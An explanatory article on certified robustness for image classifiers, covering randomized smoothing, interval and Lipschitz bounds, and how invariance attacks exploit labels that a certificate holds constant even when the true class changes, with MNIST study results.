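# How attackers can exploit the constant predictions of certified robust classifiers

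## What does a certified classifier guarantee?

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are chains of simple numerical operations (layers) whose settings are fitted to labelled examples during training. The network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) recounts how two research groups, one around Battista Biggio and one around Christian Szegedy, independently found around 2013 that classifiers are fragile. Someone who knows the network can compute a change to a photograph that is too faint for a person to notice but still flips the label. Szegedy's group named the altered photograph an adversarial example. This is a sensitivity attack, which makes a small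 change to the input that alters the classifier's label but not the true label.

For years researchers proposed defences against such attacks and other researchers broke them, which led to the development of certified classifiers. A certified classifier comes with a proof that its label does not change within a stated distance of an input, whatever method the attacker uses. The proof does not show that the label is correct, and attackers can exploit this limitation.

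Any such proof needs a measure of distance. A digital image is a list of numbers, and there are three common ways to measure the distance between two lists. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each number, add up the squares and take the square root. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The ℓ0 distance is the count of numbers that changed, regardless of the size of the change; for strings of zeros and ones it is also called the Hamming distance. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) illustrates the scale for pixel values that run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps: an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 allows a change of 255 steps in one pixel, 80 steps in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred or 8 in each of a thousand. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every number to change by 8 steps, which on a colour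 image of 32 by 32 pixels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.7.

With a distance chosen, the certificate is one line. Write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to input x. A certificate of radius r at x is a proof that

f(x') = f(x) for every x' within distance r of x.

The points within distance r of x form a ball around x, and r is the certified radius. The largest r for which the label is constant throughout the ball is the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Computing this distance exactly for a neural network is NP-hard (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), which in practice rules it out for large networks. Most methods therefore certify a radius that is provably no larger than the true one. These methods are sound, because the label is constant in every ball they certify, but not complete, because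 they can fail to certify a ball in which it is constant.

Benchmarks summarise all this as certified accuracy, the share of test items that the classifier labels correctly and also certifies at a chosen radius. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst possible attack within that radius. Accuracy under the attacks that researchers try is an upper bound, since a better attack may exist. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true worst-case accuracy lies between the two.

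### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing is the method that scales most easily to large networks, and its standard form comes from Cohen and colleagues. It can use any classifier as its base. To label an input x, it makes many copies of x, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, has the base classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The certificate covers this voting procedure, called the smoothed classifier, but not the base classifier run on its own.

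Let p be a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote, and suppose p is above one half. Then the smoothed label is constant within ℓ2 radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. Take σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, R is about 1.16. If the share drops to 0.9, R falls to 0.64, and at 0.6 it is only 0.13.

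The reason is geometric. Suppose an attacker moves x by some change δ. The whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and the defender must show that the winning label still has more than half the votes in the new cloud. All the defender knows about the base classifier is its vote share p in the old cloud, so the proof has to assume the worst base classifier that fits this fact. That turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so that every step in the direction of δ carries the cloud straight towards the rival label. For this worst case the vote share after the move is

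Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

with ‖δ‖ the ℓ2 size of the change. It stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). In the worked example, a move of 1.0 could cut the vote share from 99 to about 63 percent, which is still a majority, and at 1.16 the majority is gone. No one can improve on the formula from the vote share alone, because the worst-case base classifier really does switch labels just past R.

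No one can compute p exactly for a real network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first draw 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower bound on its share, with a 0.1 percent chance that the resulting radius is wrong. At that error rate, roughly 99,100 of the 100,000 votes have to agree to claim p = 0.99. If the lower bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains, meaning it gives the input no label. Sampling also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 votes agree, the lower bound on p is slightly below 1 and R is at most about 3.8σ.

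On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand categories, the 2019 classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 49 percent at radius 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0. Each image took 110 seconds to certify. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 images at this rate would take more than 1,500 hours of processor time. They instead train a second network to predict the vote shares in a single pass.

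For real networks, R is usually somewhat smaller than the distance at which the label flips. When Cohen and colleagues attacked correctly labelled, certified ImageNet images, they found a label change within 1.5R for 17 percent of them and within 2R for 53 percent.

### Interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds

Interval bound propagation usually uses the ℓ∞ distance. The defender replaces each input number by an interval, say 0.5 ± 0.1, and pushes the intervals through the network one layer at a time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for a layer that multiplies by a matrix W and adds a vector b: the centres μ become Wμ + b, and the half-widths r become |W|r, where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. An increasing function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, is applied to both ends of the interval. If the top label's score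 at the last layer provably exceeds every other score, the label is constant in the whole ball. The bounds can be too wide because intervals don't record how quantities vary together. If two units both compute the same x, their difference is always zero, yet the interval rule gives it twice the half-width of x. These errors accumulate over many layers, so the network needs special training to keep its intervals narrow. Training with these loose bounds still gives the best results among methods of its family, according to Kaulen and colleagues. They also found that progress at larger radii has stalled, and that the common practice of tuning on the test set has inflated the published figures.

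A Lipschitz bound caps how fast the scores can change. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the list of scores by more than L × d. For the ℓ2 distance the gap between two scores can then shrink by at most √2 × L × d, so the label is safe within

R = (top score − runner-up score) / (L√2).

Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same small image. An ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 points, but a change of about 0.07 to the image erased it. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula requires a lead of only 0.34. A large lead therefore doesn't show that a network is robust unless L is also known. Designers control L by bounding the constant of every layer, since these constants multiply, and certification then takes a single pass with no sampling. The main complaint about this approach was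 long its poor results on large image collections. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled it to networks with billions of parameters and beat earlier work on ImageNet by 8 percent at radius 1. Smoothing is related to this method, because Φ⁻¹(vote share) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ for any base classifier.

These guarantees are all theorems about exact numbers, and the software that applies them can have bugs. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed implementation that reported 98.42 percent of a digit-recognition test set as certified robust, although adversarial examples existed inside the radius. Even when every certificate is true, a label that stays constant within the radius can still be wrong.

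### Certifying clean inputs and certifying received inputs

People use certificates in two settings, and what a defender may conclude differs between them.

In a benchmark, the tester computes a clean-input certificate, which is a certificate for an unaltered test item x whose true label is known. If the classifier labels x correctly and certifies radius r, then every altered version of x within r gets the same label, so no sensitivity attack within that radius can succeed against x. The tester knows this only for items in the test set. The share of those items that are certified is a statistical estimate of the share among future inputs, like any other test score.

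In use, the defender receives an input x̃ that may already have been altered, and certifies it without seeing the clean original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) describes how such a received-input certificate works. Suppose the attacker can move a clean input x to any point in a ball around x. The defender then has to consider every clean input that could have been turned into x̃. This set is the inverse ball. For ℓ2 and the other distances above, it is the ball of the same radius around x̃, because these distances are symmetric. For text it can differ. If the attacker can insert words, for example, the defender has to check what happens when words are deleted from x̃. If the label is constant over the inverse ball, the defender uses it. Otherwise the system abstains.

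A defender who follows this rule can conclude that if the attacker stayed within the budget, x̃ has the label the classifier would have given the original, so the attack achieved nothing. But the certificate doesn't show whether anyone altered x̃, and if the classifier would have mislabeled the original, x̃ gets the same wrong label.

The two settings also require different radii. Suppose a clean image has a certified radius of 0.6 and an attacker moves it by 0.5. The benchmark counts this as a success because the label did not change. However, the altered image may have a certified radius of only 0.1, and a system that requires a radius of 0.5 for every image it receives would then reject it. To guarantee an answer after any change of size ε, the defender needs a clean radius of about 2ε.

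### A constant label and a correct label

The true label of an input x, written c(x), is the class assigned by an oracle, which is a competent human or some other agreed standard. A certificate does not involve c. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has a valid certificate at every input, for every radius, because its label never changes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a version for smoothing, in which the classifier returns the same label with an expected share of 0.75 everywhere. With σ = 0.5, it would certify a radius of 0.34 around every input. Benchmarks therefore count only inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. On ten equally common classes, the "cat" classifier has a certified accuracy of 10 percent at every radius.

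Useful classifiers have a milder form of the same problem. A certificate shows that a prediction is "stable", not that it is "correct", in the words of Brau and colleagues. A network that confidently mislabels an input gives the same wrong label throughout the certified ball. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' ImageNet results, randomized smoothing certified 70 percent of images at radius 0.14, but its certified accuracy was 56 percent. The other 14 percent of images, about one in five of those certified, had a certificate and a wrong label without any attack. In certificate spoofing, an attacker produces such cases on purpose by altering an input until the classifier gives it a wrong label and certifies it.

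Even when the classifier labels x correctly, "robust" can mean two different things. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, separate them:

- constant in the ball: f(x') = c(x) for every x' within r of x;
- exact in the ball: f(x') = c(x') for every x' within r of x.

Clean-input certificates, together with a correct label at x, establish the constant version, but a user presumably wants the exact version. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) had drawn much the same distinction a year earlier in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. They argued that an attack should count as successful when the classifier is wrong about the altered input, and they named two conditions under which the competing definitions agree: the classifier is right on the original input ("initial correctness"), and small changes do not alter the true label ("truth proximity").

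The truth proximity condition can fail unnoticed. Let ε*(x) be the class-change distance, the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If r is below ε*(x), the whole ball lies inside one true class, so c(x') equals c(x) throughout and the two definitions are the same. If a true class boundary crosses the ball, the definitions conflict, because some x' in the ball has a different true label and a classifier that is constant in the ball must get that x' wrong. A certificate with a large enough radius therefore proves that the classifier makes an error near x. An attacker who searches for that x' is carrying out an invariance attack, a small change that alters the true label but not the classifier's label.

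A perfect classifier can also fail under the constant definition. Gourdeau and colleagues use the example of parity, where the true label depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so a classifier that always computes parity correctly fails the constant test at every input, for any radius of one bit or more.

Researchers certify constancy mostly because they can check it using only the classifier and the correct label of x. Checking the exact definition would require the true label of every point in the ball, which nobody has outside toy problems. Gourdeau's later thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), describes the constant definition's guarantee as a kind of stability, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

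More data from the same source does not necessarily help either. In one of the proofs by Gourdeau and colleagues, the true label is either the first bit of the input or the second, and the two bits are equal in all naturally occurring inputs, so every example fits both rules, however many the learner collects. An attacker who flips one of the two bits creates an input on which the rules disagree. For at least one choice of the true rule, the expected share of inputs on which such an attack succeeds is at least half.

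The two definitions can give very different measures of robustness. Diochnos and colleagues compared them for rules of the form "answer yes if all of these bits are 1", with inputs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose the true rule uses 2 bits, and the classifier has learned a rule that uses those 2 and 18 others. By their formulas, an attacker has to flip 10 bits on average to change the classifier's answer, which makes the classifier look very robust. But the attacker never has to flip more than 3 bits to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. Setting the 2 bits in the true rule to 1 is usually enough, because the right answer is then yes and the classifier still answers no.

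## How can an input change its true class while the certified label stays the same?

Invariance attacks first appeared in work on image classifiers without certificates. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a network that they could run backwards, from its outputs to an image. The network produced as many output numbers as the image has pixel values, but used only 1,000 of them as its scores for the ImageNet classes and ignored the rest. The researchers combined the 1,000 scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate was 29.5 percent, compared with 24.7 to 30.4 percent for the standard networks they tested. For one of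 the standard designs, they used a numerical search to find images that looked like one photograph but had approximately the same scores as another.

Their definition put no limit on the size of the change, and it could refer to the outputs of any layer. A certificate concerns only the final label, and only within a ball. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore narrowed the definition. Take a classifier f, the true labelling c, and a clean input x that f labels correctly. An invariance attack of size ε is an input x* that meets three conditions:

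- the classifier's label stays the same: f(x*) = f(x);
- the true label changes to another class: c(x*) ≠ c(x), and x* still belongs to some class;
- the change is small: x* lies within distance ε of x.

The second condition assumes an oracle that may decline to answer, as a person sorting images of digits would if shown a picture of static. To meet the condition, an attacker who alters an image of a 3 has to make it show something else, such as a 5. Smearing the 3 until nobody can read it is not enough.

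Without the third condition, the limit ε, the attack is trivial. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an image of an 8 but also labels a 3 in the test set as an 8. The 3 meets the first two conditions, although nobody altered anything. Every classifier that ever mislabels another digit as an 8 would then be open to attack at every 8 it labels correctly, and the definition would add nothing to the ordinary error rate. The limit ε restricts the attack to a ball around one clean input, the same region that a certificate covers.

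### Why a large enough radius guarantees an error

The class-change distance needs one refinement to match the definition of an invariance attack, because a change that leaves the input without any class does not count:

ε*(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which x + δ belongs to a class other than c(x).

If a classifier f has a certified radius r at x, it predicts the same label for every input within distance r of x. Let ε*(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true class. If r is at least ε*(x), the ball of radius r around x contains inputs from at least two true classes, so f gives at least one of them a wrong label.

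To prove this, let x' be the nearest input to x that has a different true class. Its distance from x is ε*(x), which is at most r, so x' lies in the ball and f(x') = f(x). But c(x') and c(x) differ, and one label cannot equal both, so f is wrong at x or at x'. If f is right at x, which is the case that benchmarks count as a success, then the error is at x', and x' is an invariance attack. (Sometimes no nearest input exists, because the boundary itself belongs to the class of x. Then ε*(x) is the distance to the boundary, and the argument needs r to be larger than ε*(x).)

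The proof doesn't depend on the network, its training or the certification method, so it applies to randomized smoothing, interval bounds and Lipschitz bounds. A better method that certifies larger balls makes the condition easier to meet. But the proof shows only that an error exists. The mislabelled inputs may fill a tiny part of the ball, and an attacker still has to find one. Nobody knows ε*(x) for photographs. Each successful invariance attack on x gives an upper bound on it, but a lower bound would require judging every image in the ball.

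### An example on a line

Suppose that every input is a single number, and its true class is A up to 0 and B above 0. Half of the clean inputs are at −0.3, in class A, and half are at 0.9, in class B. A threshold classifier predicts A up to its threshold and B above it, and its certified radius at any input is the distance to the threshold. Two such classifiers compare as follows.

| Threshold | Radius at −0.3 | Radius at 0.9 | Certified accuracy at 0.5 | Inputs with a wrong label |
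|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 50% | none |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 100% | above 0, up to 0.3 |

The threshold at 0 is correct everywhere, but it certifies only the class B items at radius 0.5. The threshold at 0.3 certifies every item at that radius. For a class A item at −0.3, the certified ball runs from −0.8 to 0.2, and the part above 0 belongs to class B. An attacker can move this item by 0.4, to 0.1, where its true class is B but the classifier still predicts A. The item's class-change distance is 0.3, well inside the certified radius.

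The classifier with the higher certified accuracy is the wrong one to choose. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the two, because both thresholds label every clean item correctly. Adding more clean items wouldn't help, since they would sit at the same two places. Reducing the test radius to 0.25 removes the preference for the wrong classifier but doesn't favor the right one, because both then score 100 percent, as does every threshold between about −0.05 and 0.65.

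The clean items are 1.2 apart, so a perfect score is possible at any radius below 0.6. Gourdeau and colleagues point out that this spacing limits a perfect score under the constant definition, because the balls around items of different classes must not meet. The safe radius depends instead on ε*, which is only 0.3 for the class A items. At radii between 0.3 and 0.6, a classifier can achieve a perfect score only if it misclassifies some inputs.

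The ranking gets worse if the test radius exceeds even the spacing limit. Suppose the class A items are at 0, the class B items are at 1, the true boundary is at 0.5, and the test radius is 0.6. The correct threshold has a certified radius of 0.5 at every item, so its certified accuracy is zero. A classifier that answers A to everything scores 50 percent, and no classifier can do better, because the balls around the two classes overlap. In *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, Chowdhury and Urner (2021) show that in some one-dimensional problems with cleanly separated classes, a radius slightly too large makes the most robust classifier and the most accurate one disagree on half of all inputs. They also prove that if only a small share of inputs lies within the chosen radius of the true boundary, the most robust classifier loses at most that share in accuracy.

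#### What happens when the altered input arrives

The certificates so far were clean-input certificates. Now suppose a defender uses the threshold at 0.3 and receives the altered input 0.1. The classifier labels it A, and the received-input certificate has a radius of 0.2, the distance from 0.1 to the threshold. A defender who requires a radius of 0.5 rejects the input, but one who requires only 0.2 accepts it with the wrong label.

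In this example, requiring a certified radius of at least 0.5 catches every error, because the mislabelled inputs all lie between 0 and 0.3 and have radii below 0.3. But it also rejects some correctly labelled inputs, such as a class B item that someone has moved from 0.9 to 0.75, where the radius is only 0.45. The protection also depends on the mislabelled region being narrow. A wider region would contain mislabelled inputs far enough from the threshold to have large certificates.

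The defender who required a radius of only 0.2 was in effect assuming that attackers move inputs by at most 0.2, which is too little to bring −0.3 across the true boundary. The attack needed a move of 0.4, which is more than the received-input check allows for but less than the clean radius of 0.5 in the benchmark. The mistake is to read the benchmark as protection against moves of up to 0.5 while accepting received inputs with a radius of 0.2. The label A still correctly describes the sender's item before the attack. Whether a defender wants to know the item's original class or its current one depends on the application.

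#### The same error from two starting points

The input 0.1 counts as an invariance attack because the attacker started from −0.3. Starting from the class B item at 0.9, the same input is a sensitivity attack of size 0.8, because the true label stays B while the classifier's label changes to A. Jacobsen and colleagues call this a change of reference. Because of it, the two kinds of attack can lead to the same errors when changes can be of any size. When size is limited, the errors they lead to can differ. A tester who tries every sensitivity attack up to 0.5 from both clean items will never reach 0.1, although it is only 0.4 away from the clean item at −0.3.

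The same one-sidedness can occur in many dimensions. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) studied the task of telling which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. Their classifier measured a point's distance from the centre using only 490 of the 500 coordinates, and it was still almost perfectly accurate on ordinary test points. Leaving out coordinates can only shorten the measured distance, so the classifier may mistake an outer point for an inner one but never the reverse, and a search for sensitivity attacks from the inner sphere finds no errors. However, an attacker who starts on the inner sphere can change the ten missing coordinates until the point is on the outer sphere, and the classifier will still answer "inner".

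### Equal distances, different changes in meaning

In the example on the line, a better choice of radius would have prevented the attack. The problem is harder for images, because changes of the same size can have very different effects on the content.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input of the same class as x is closer to x than any input of another class. Ordinary distance fails this test even on the line, where −0.3 is closer to 0.1, which is in another class, than to −0.9, which is in the same class. When the test fails at x, some harmless change is larger than some class-changing one. A ball large enough to contain the harmless change therefore also contains the class-changing one, and a classifier that is constant on the ball has to keep the same label for both. With a smaller ball, the classifier may change its label after the harmless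 change. An aligned distance would avoid this problem, but building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

They replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph, an ℓ2 change of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry in another, an ℓ2 change of 22. Random noise of the same ℓ2 size is imperceptible in these photographs because it spreads the change across the whole image, while replacing an object concentrates it in one area. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. A distance of 19 is enough to change all of them by about 0.05, or to change those in a patch of 44 by 44 pixels by 0.25. Such a patch covers 4 percent of the image and could hold a small bird. A classifier with a certified radius of 19 at the goldfinch photograph would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. With a smaller radius, its guarantee would not cover the noise.

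Other distance measures have the same defect. Tramèr and colleagues cite a patterned ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain, which is also an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size, however, means nothing to a viewer.

#### How far apart classes are for human viewers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured how changes to an image affect the category people see. They showed 119 participants each image for a fifth of a second and asked which of nine animal categories it belonged to. The typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs is about 130, and they estimated that random changes of up to 30 leave people's answers stable. They then used a neural network to find the direction of the change. Changes found with an ordinarily trained network barely affected people.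 With a network that had been through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, a change of 30 was enough to make about 90 percent of people's answers differ from the original category. When the changes were aimed at a particular category, people chose it 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Blending in a photograph of the target category, within the same limit, had almost no effect.

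Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference, so haste does not seem to explain the result. Still, a distance of 30 is ten times the radius of 3 at which Cohen and colleagues could certify only a few ImageNet photographs. With the best guide network, the chosen category rose above 10 percent of answers at a distance of about 9. These experiments show that ℓ2 distance and human judgement disagree on ImageNet, but most of the class changes lie outside the balls that anyone can certify there.

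For smaller images, changes within the radius that researchers usually test can already alter the true class. CIFAR-10 contains 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, and its standard ℓ∞ limit is 8/255. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best network within this limit, and it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 altered test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled these 2,629 images. The original label no longer fitted 727 of them. Most of the 727 had become ambiguous, which does not count as a change of class. But in 39 percent of the 727, or roughly 280 images, a majority of the human raters chose the same new class as the network, and the images showed that class clearly.

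If the raters were right, ε*(x) is at most 8/255 for those 280 or so test images. The benchmark marks the network wrong on them because its label changed, even though the new label matches what people see. A classifier certified to 8/255 on the same images would get full credit for keeping a label that is no longer true. The study is small and the raters were not independent of the project, so the exact share is uncertain. The 280 images are only about 3 percent of the test set, but an attacker who can choose which image to alter needs only one of them.

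A mathematical result suggests that short distances to another class are hard to avoid. In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove a limit on robustness that holds for any way of sorting images into classes, including sorting by people. The limit applies to any class that contains at most half of all possible images of a given size. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, it implies that fewer than 3 percent of the images in such a class keep their label under every change to 584 of the 150,528 numbers that encode an image. With the usual 256 brightness levels, a second formula gives the same share for ℓ2 changes of about 6.

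The theorem is weaker evidence about photographs than it may seem. It counts all possible images, nearly all of which look like static, so the few images that people care about could be exceptions. It also allows the change to lead to "no label" instead of another class, and ε* excludes such changes. Dai and Gifford's example may be more persuasive. A line drawing of a parachute, laid over a photograph or static, adds a recognisable object while changing few pixels. They note that line drawings can still be large in ℓ2 distance, so the example mainly concerns ℓ0 distance and other measures under which changing few numbers counts as a small change.

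### Searching for an invariance attack

An attacker cannot learn from the existence proof where the class-changing input is. An ordinary sensitivity attack can use the classifier's scores to guide its search, but those scores are of little use here because the attacker wants the true class to change while the label stays the same. The oracle that determines the true class is a person, who is too slow to consult at every step.

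Tramèr and colleagues get around this by starting from images whose true class is already known. They worked with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels. Suppose the attacker wants to turn a particular 8 into something else while changing as few pixels as possible. The search goes as follows:

1. Collect the training images of all other digits, leaving out the least typical fifth.
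2. Make many versions of each by rotating it up to 20 degrees, shifting it up to 6 pixels, slanting it up to 20 percent and resizing it up to 50 percent. A 3 normally remains a 3 under such changes.
3. Pick the version that is closest to the 8. In their illustration it is a 3 that lies almost on top of the 8.
4. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half of the brightness range.
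5. Group the marked pixels into patches and apply every combination of patches to the 8. Three patches give eight candidates.
6. Score the candidates with an image generator trained on digits, which estimates how plausible each is as an example of the new class, and keep a plausible one.

The second and third steps align the digits because two digits with the same shape can be far apart in pixel distance if one sits slightly to the left. The last two steps remove changes that do not affect the class. For instance, erasing the strokes that close an 8's loops on the left is enough to turn it into a 3. Other differences between the two images, such as a slightly longer tail, only add to the distance. Removing these unneeded changes halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful attacks changed about 26 of the 784 pixels.

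Under the ℓ∞ distance, the attacker may change every pixel, but each by only a limited amount. The researchers choose a promising target class by hand, such as a 7 or a 4 for a 1. They align an example of that class with the original and move every pixel towards it as far as the limit allows. With a limit of 0.4, the strokes of the new digit appear in grey and the unwanted strokes of the old one fade.

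Jacobsen and colleagues consider a simple classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. If an image contains only pure black and white, no ℓ∞ change below 0.5 affects the rounded version. The label is therefore provably constant at any radius below 0.5, whatever network follows the rounding. But if an attacker adds the strokes of a 4 to a 1 in 40 percent grey, a person sees a 4, while the classifier's label stays the same because rounding deletes the new strokes.

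The search doesn't use the classifier under attack, because human labels are expensive and the researchers preferred one set of altered images that they could try on every model. An attacker can therefore rely on a certificate instead of access to the model. If a published certificate for the clean input covers the distance to the altered image, the classifier is certain to keep its label, and the attacker only has to make sure that people see the new class. This can fail, as people agreed on a new label for 55 of the 100 digits altered by the pixel-count version of the search. The search also takes several minutes per image and relies on pixel distance being a sensible way to compare images, which is true for centred digits but rarely for photographs.

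An attacker can use the guided changes of Gaziv and colleagues to search among photographs. The attacker takes an adversarially trained network, chooses a target class and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise that class's score, bringing the image back into the allowed ball after each step. A batch of 100 images takes under five minutes on one graphics processor. The search uses the network as a substitute for human judgement, so people still have to confirm the result.

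For some tasks, a computer can check exactly whether a change to the input changes its true class. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (Dong and Qin, 2026) uses the minimum spanning tree problem, where the goal is to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network. The classifier labels each link as in or out of that set. If someone attaches a new group of points through a single link, no original label changes, because no loop passes through the new link. If two links attach the group, they close a loop, and the link with the highest weight on that loop drops out of the tree. When that link is one of the originals, its true label changes. A standard algorithm can check every case, so Dong and Qin could generate harmless and class-changing additions of nearly the same form without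 asking people to label them.

They then trained networks to ignore the harmless additions. On small graphs, the share of cases in which such an addition wrongly changed a prediction fell from 2.91 percent to between 0.52 and 2.02 percent, depending on the training method. But when an addition did change the answer, the share of cases in which the networks changed their prediction for the affected link also fell, from 97.6 percent to between 66.0 and 79.0 percent. Accuracy on unaltered graphs hardly changed. These networks had no certificates, and the additions were not limited by a radius. Still, the finding removes one doubt about invariance attacks on images, that the supposed change of class might only reflect the opinions of the people who judged it.

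## What happened when certified models were tested this way?

Tramèr and colleagues tested their altered digits on people, then on classifiers. They used MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained classifiers to withstand large changes. They needed such classifiers because one that switches its label after a tiny change can't be shown to keep its label when it should change.

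### How people labelled the altered digits

The researchers used automated attacks to make three altered versions of each of 100 random digits from the test set. One version changed as few pixels as possible (ℓ0), and the other two changed each pixel by at most 0.3 and 0.4 of the brightness range, respectively (ℓ∞). One researcher also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit, until each seemed to show a different digit. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of which were unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on a label other than the original.

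The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of the 100 digits. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21 percent and the hand-made changes on 26 percent. At 0.4, those rates rose to 37 percent and 88 percent. Carelessness can't explain the new labels, because everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits and more than 90 percent agreed on the other two.

At a distance of 0.4, the automated search clearly misses most of the possible class changes. At 0.3, a person using an image editor did hardly better than the search. The class-change distance for many MNIST digits therefore seems to lie between 0.3 and 0.4, although this estimate depends on one person's skill.

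### The certified model

The certified model came from Zhang, Chen and colleagues' 2019 work on CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval bound propagation with tighter bounds. Its certified accuracy on MNIST is 87 percent at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on all 100 digits from the automated attack at 0.4, including those that people still read as the original digit. The model gave 96 percent of them the original label, which a benchmark would count as correct. Its labels matched people's on only 63 percent (the paper's introduction says 60 percent). On the 50 hand-made digits, its labels matched people's 12 percent of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

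The model's 63 percent is misleadingly high because the old label was still right on most of these images. People saw a new digit in 37 of the 100. The model departed from the old label on only 4 images, so it recognised the new digit in at most 4 of those 37. An ordinary, undefended network recognised it in about half of them.

Most of these errors follow from the proof alone. Suppose that 87 of the 100 digits had a certificate at 0.4, as in the test set overall. Then at most 13 of the 37 changed digits lacked a certificate, so the model had to mislabel at least 24 of them. By the same reasoning, it had to mislabel at least 75 percent of the hand-made digits, and it mislabelled 88 percent. The certificates were all valid, but a model with "87 percent certified accuracy" can still be right about fewer than 87 percent of attacked images.

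The evidence covers only one certified model and 150 altered images from one very simple dataset. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.4 is also extreme because it is close to 0.5. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn every possible image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can have a certified radius of 0.5 at images of two different classes. Nobody would choose 0.4 for photographs, but researchers chose it for MNIST and competed on it.

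#### What a defender who certifies received inputs would have seen

Tramèr and colleagues report which label the model gave each altered digit, but they don't report anywhere in the main text or appendices whether the model could certify that label for the altered digit. The 87 percent figure is for certificates on the clean digits, and an altered digit can have a much smaller certified radius than the clean one.

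The classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white is an example. When an attacker draws a 4 in 40 percent grey over a 1, the new strokes are only 0.1 below the rounding threshold. Brightening them by slightly more than 0.1 would turn them white, and a network that classifies digits accurately would then output 4. The certified radius at the altered image is therefore only about 0.1, and a defender who requires a radius of 0.4 for every received image would reject it.

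The MNIST study refutes a claim about benchmark scores, but it doesn't show that the attack gets past a defender who certifies each received image at the full radius. Showing that would also require measuring the certified radii of the same images.

### Undefended and adversarially trained models

The researchers also ran six uncertified classifiers on the digits that people had relabelled. ABS, in the table below, compares an image with those a learned generator produces for each digit, and Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. "ℓ0 Sparse" is a defence against changes to a few pixels. The sensitivity columns give the share of digits that each classifier still labels correctly under sensitivity attacks. In the ℓ0 case, these attacks changed up to 25 pixels. The invariance columns give the share of relabelled digits for which the classifier's label matches the one people gave.

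| Classifier | Sensitivity, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Invariance, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Sensitivity, ℓ0 | Invariance, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 43% | 58% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 63% | 47% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 0% | 56% |
| ℓ0 Sparse | 8% | 19% | 45% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained, ℓ2 2.0 | 1% | 5% | 40% | 27% |

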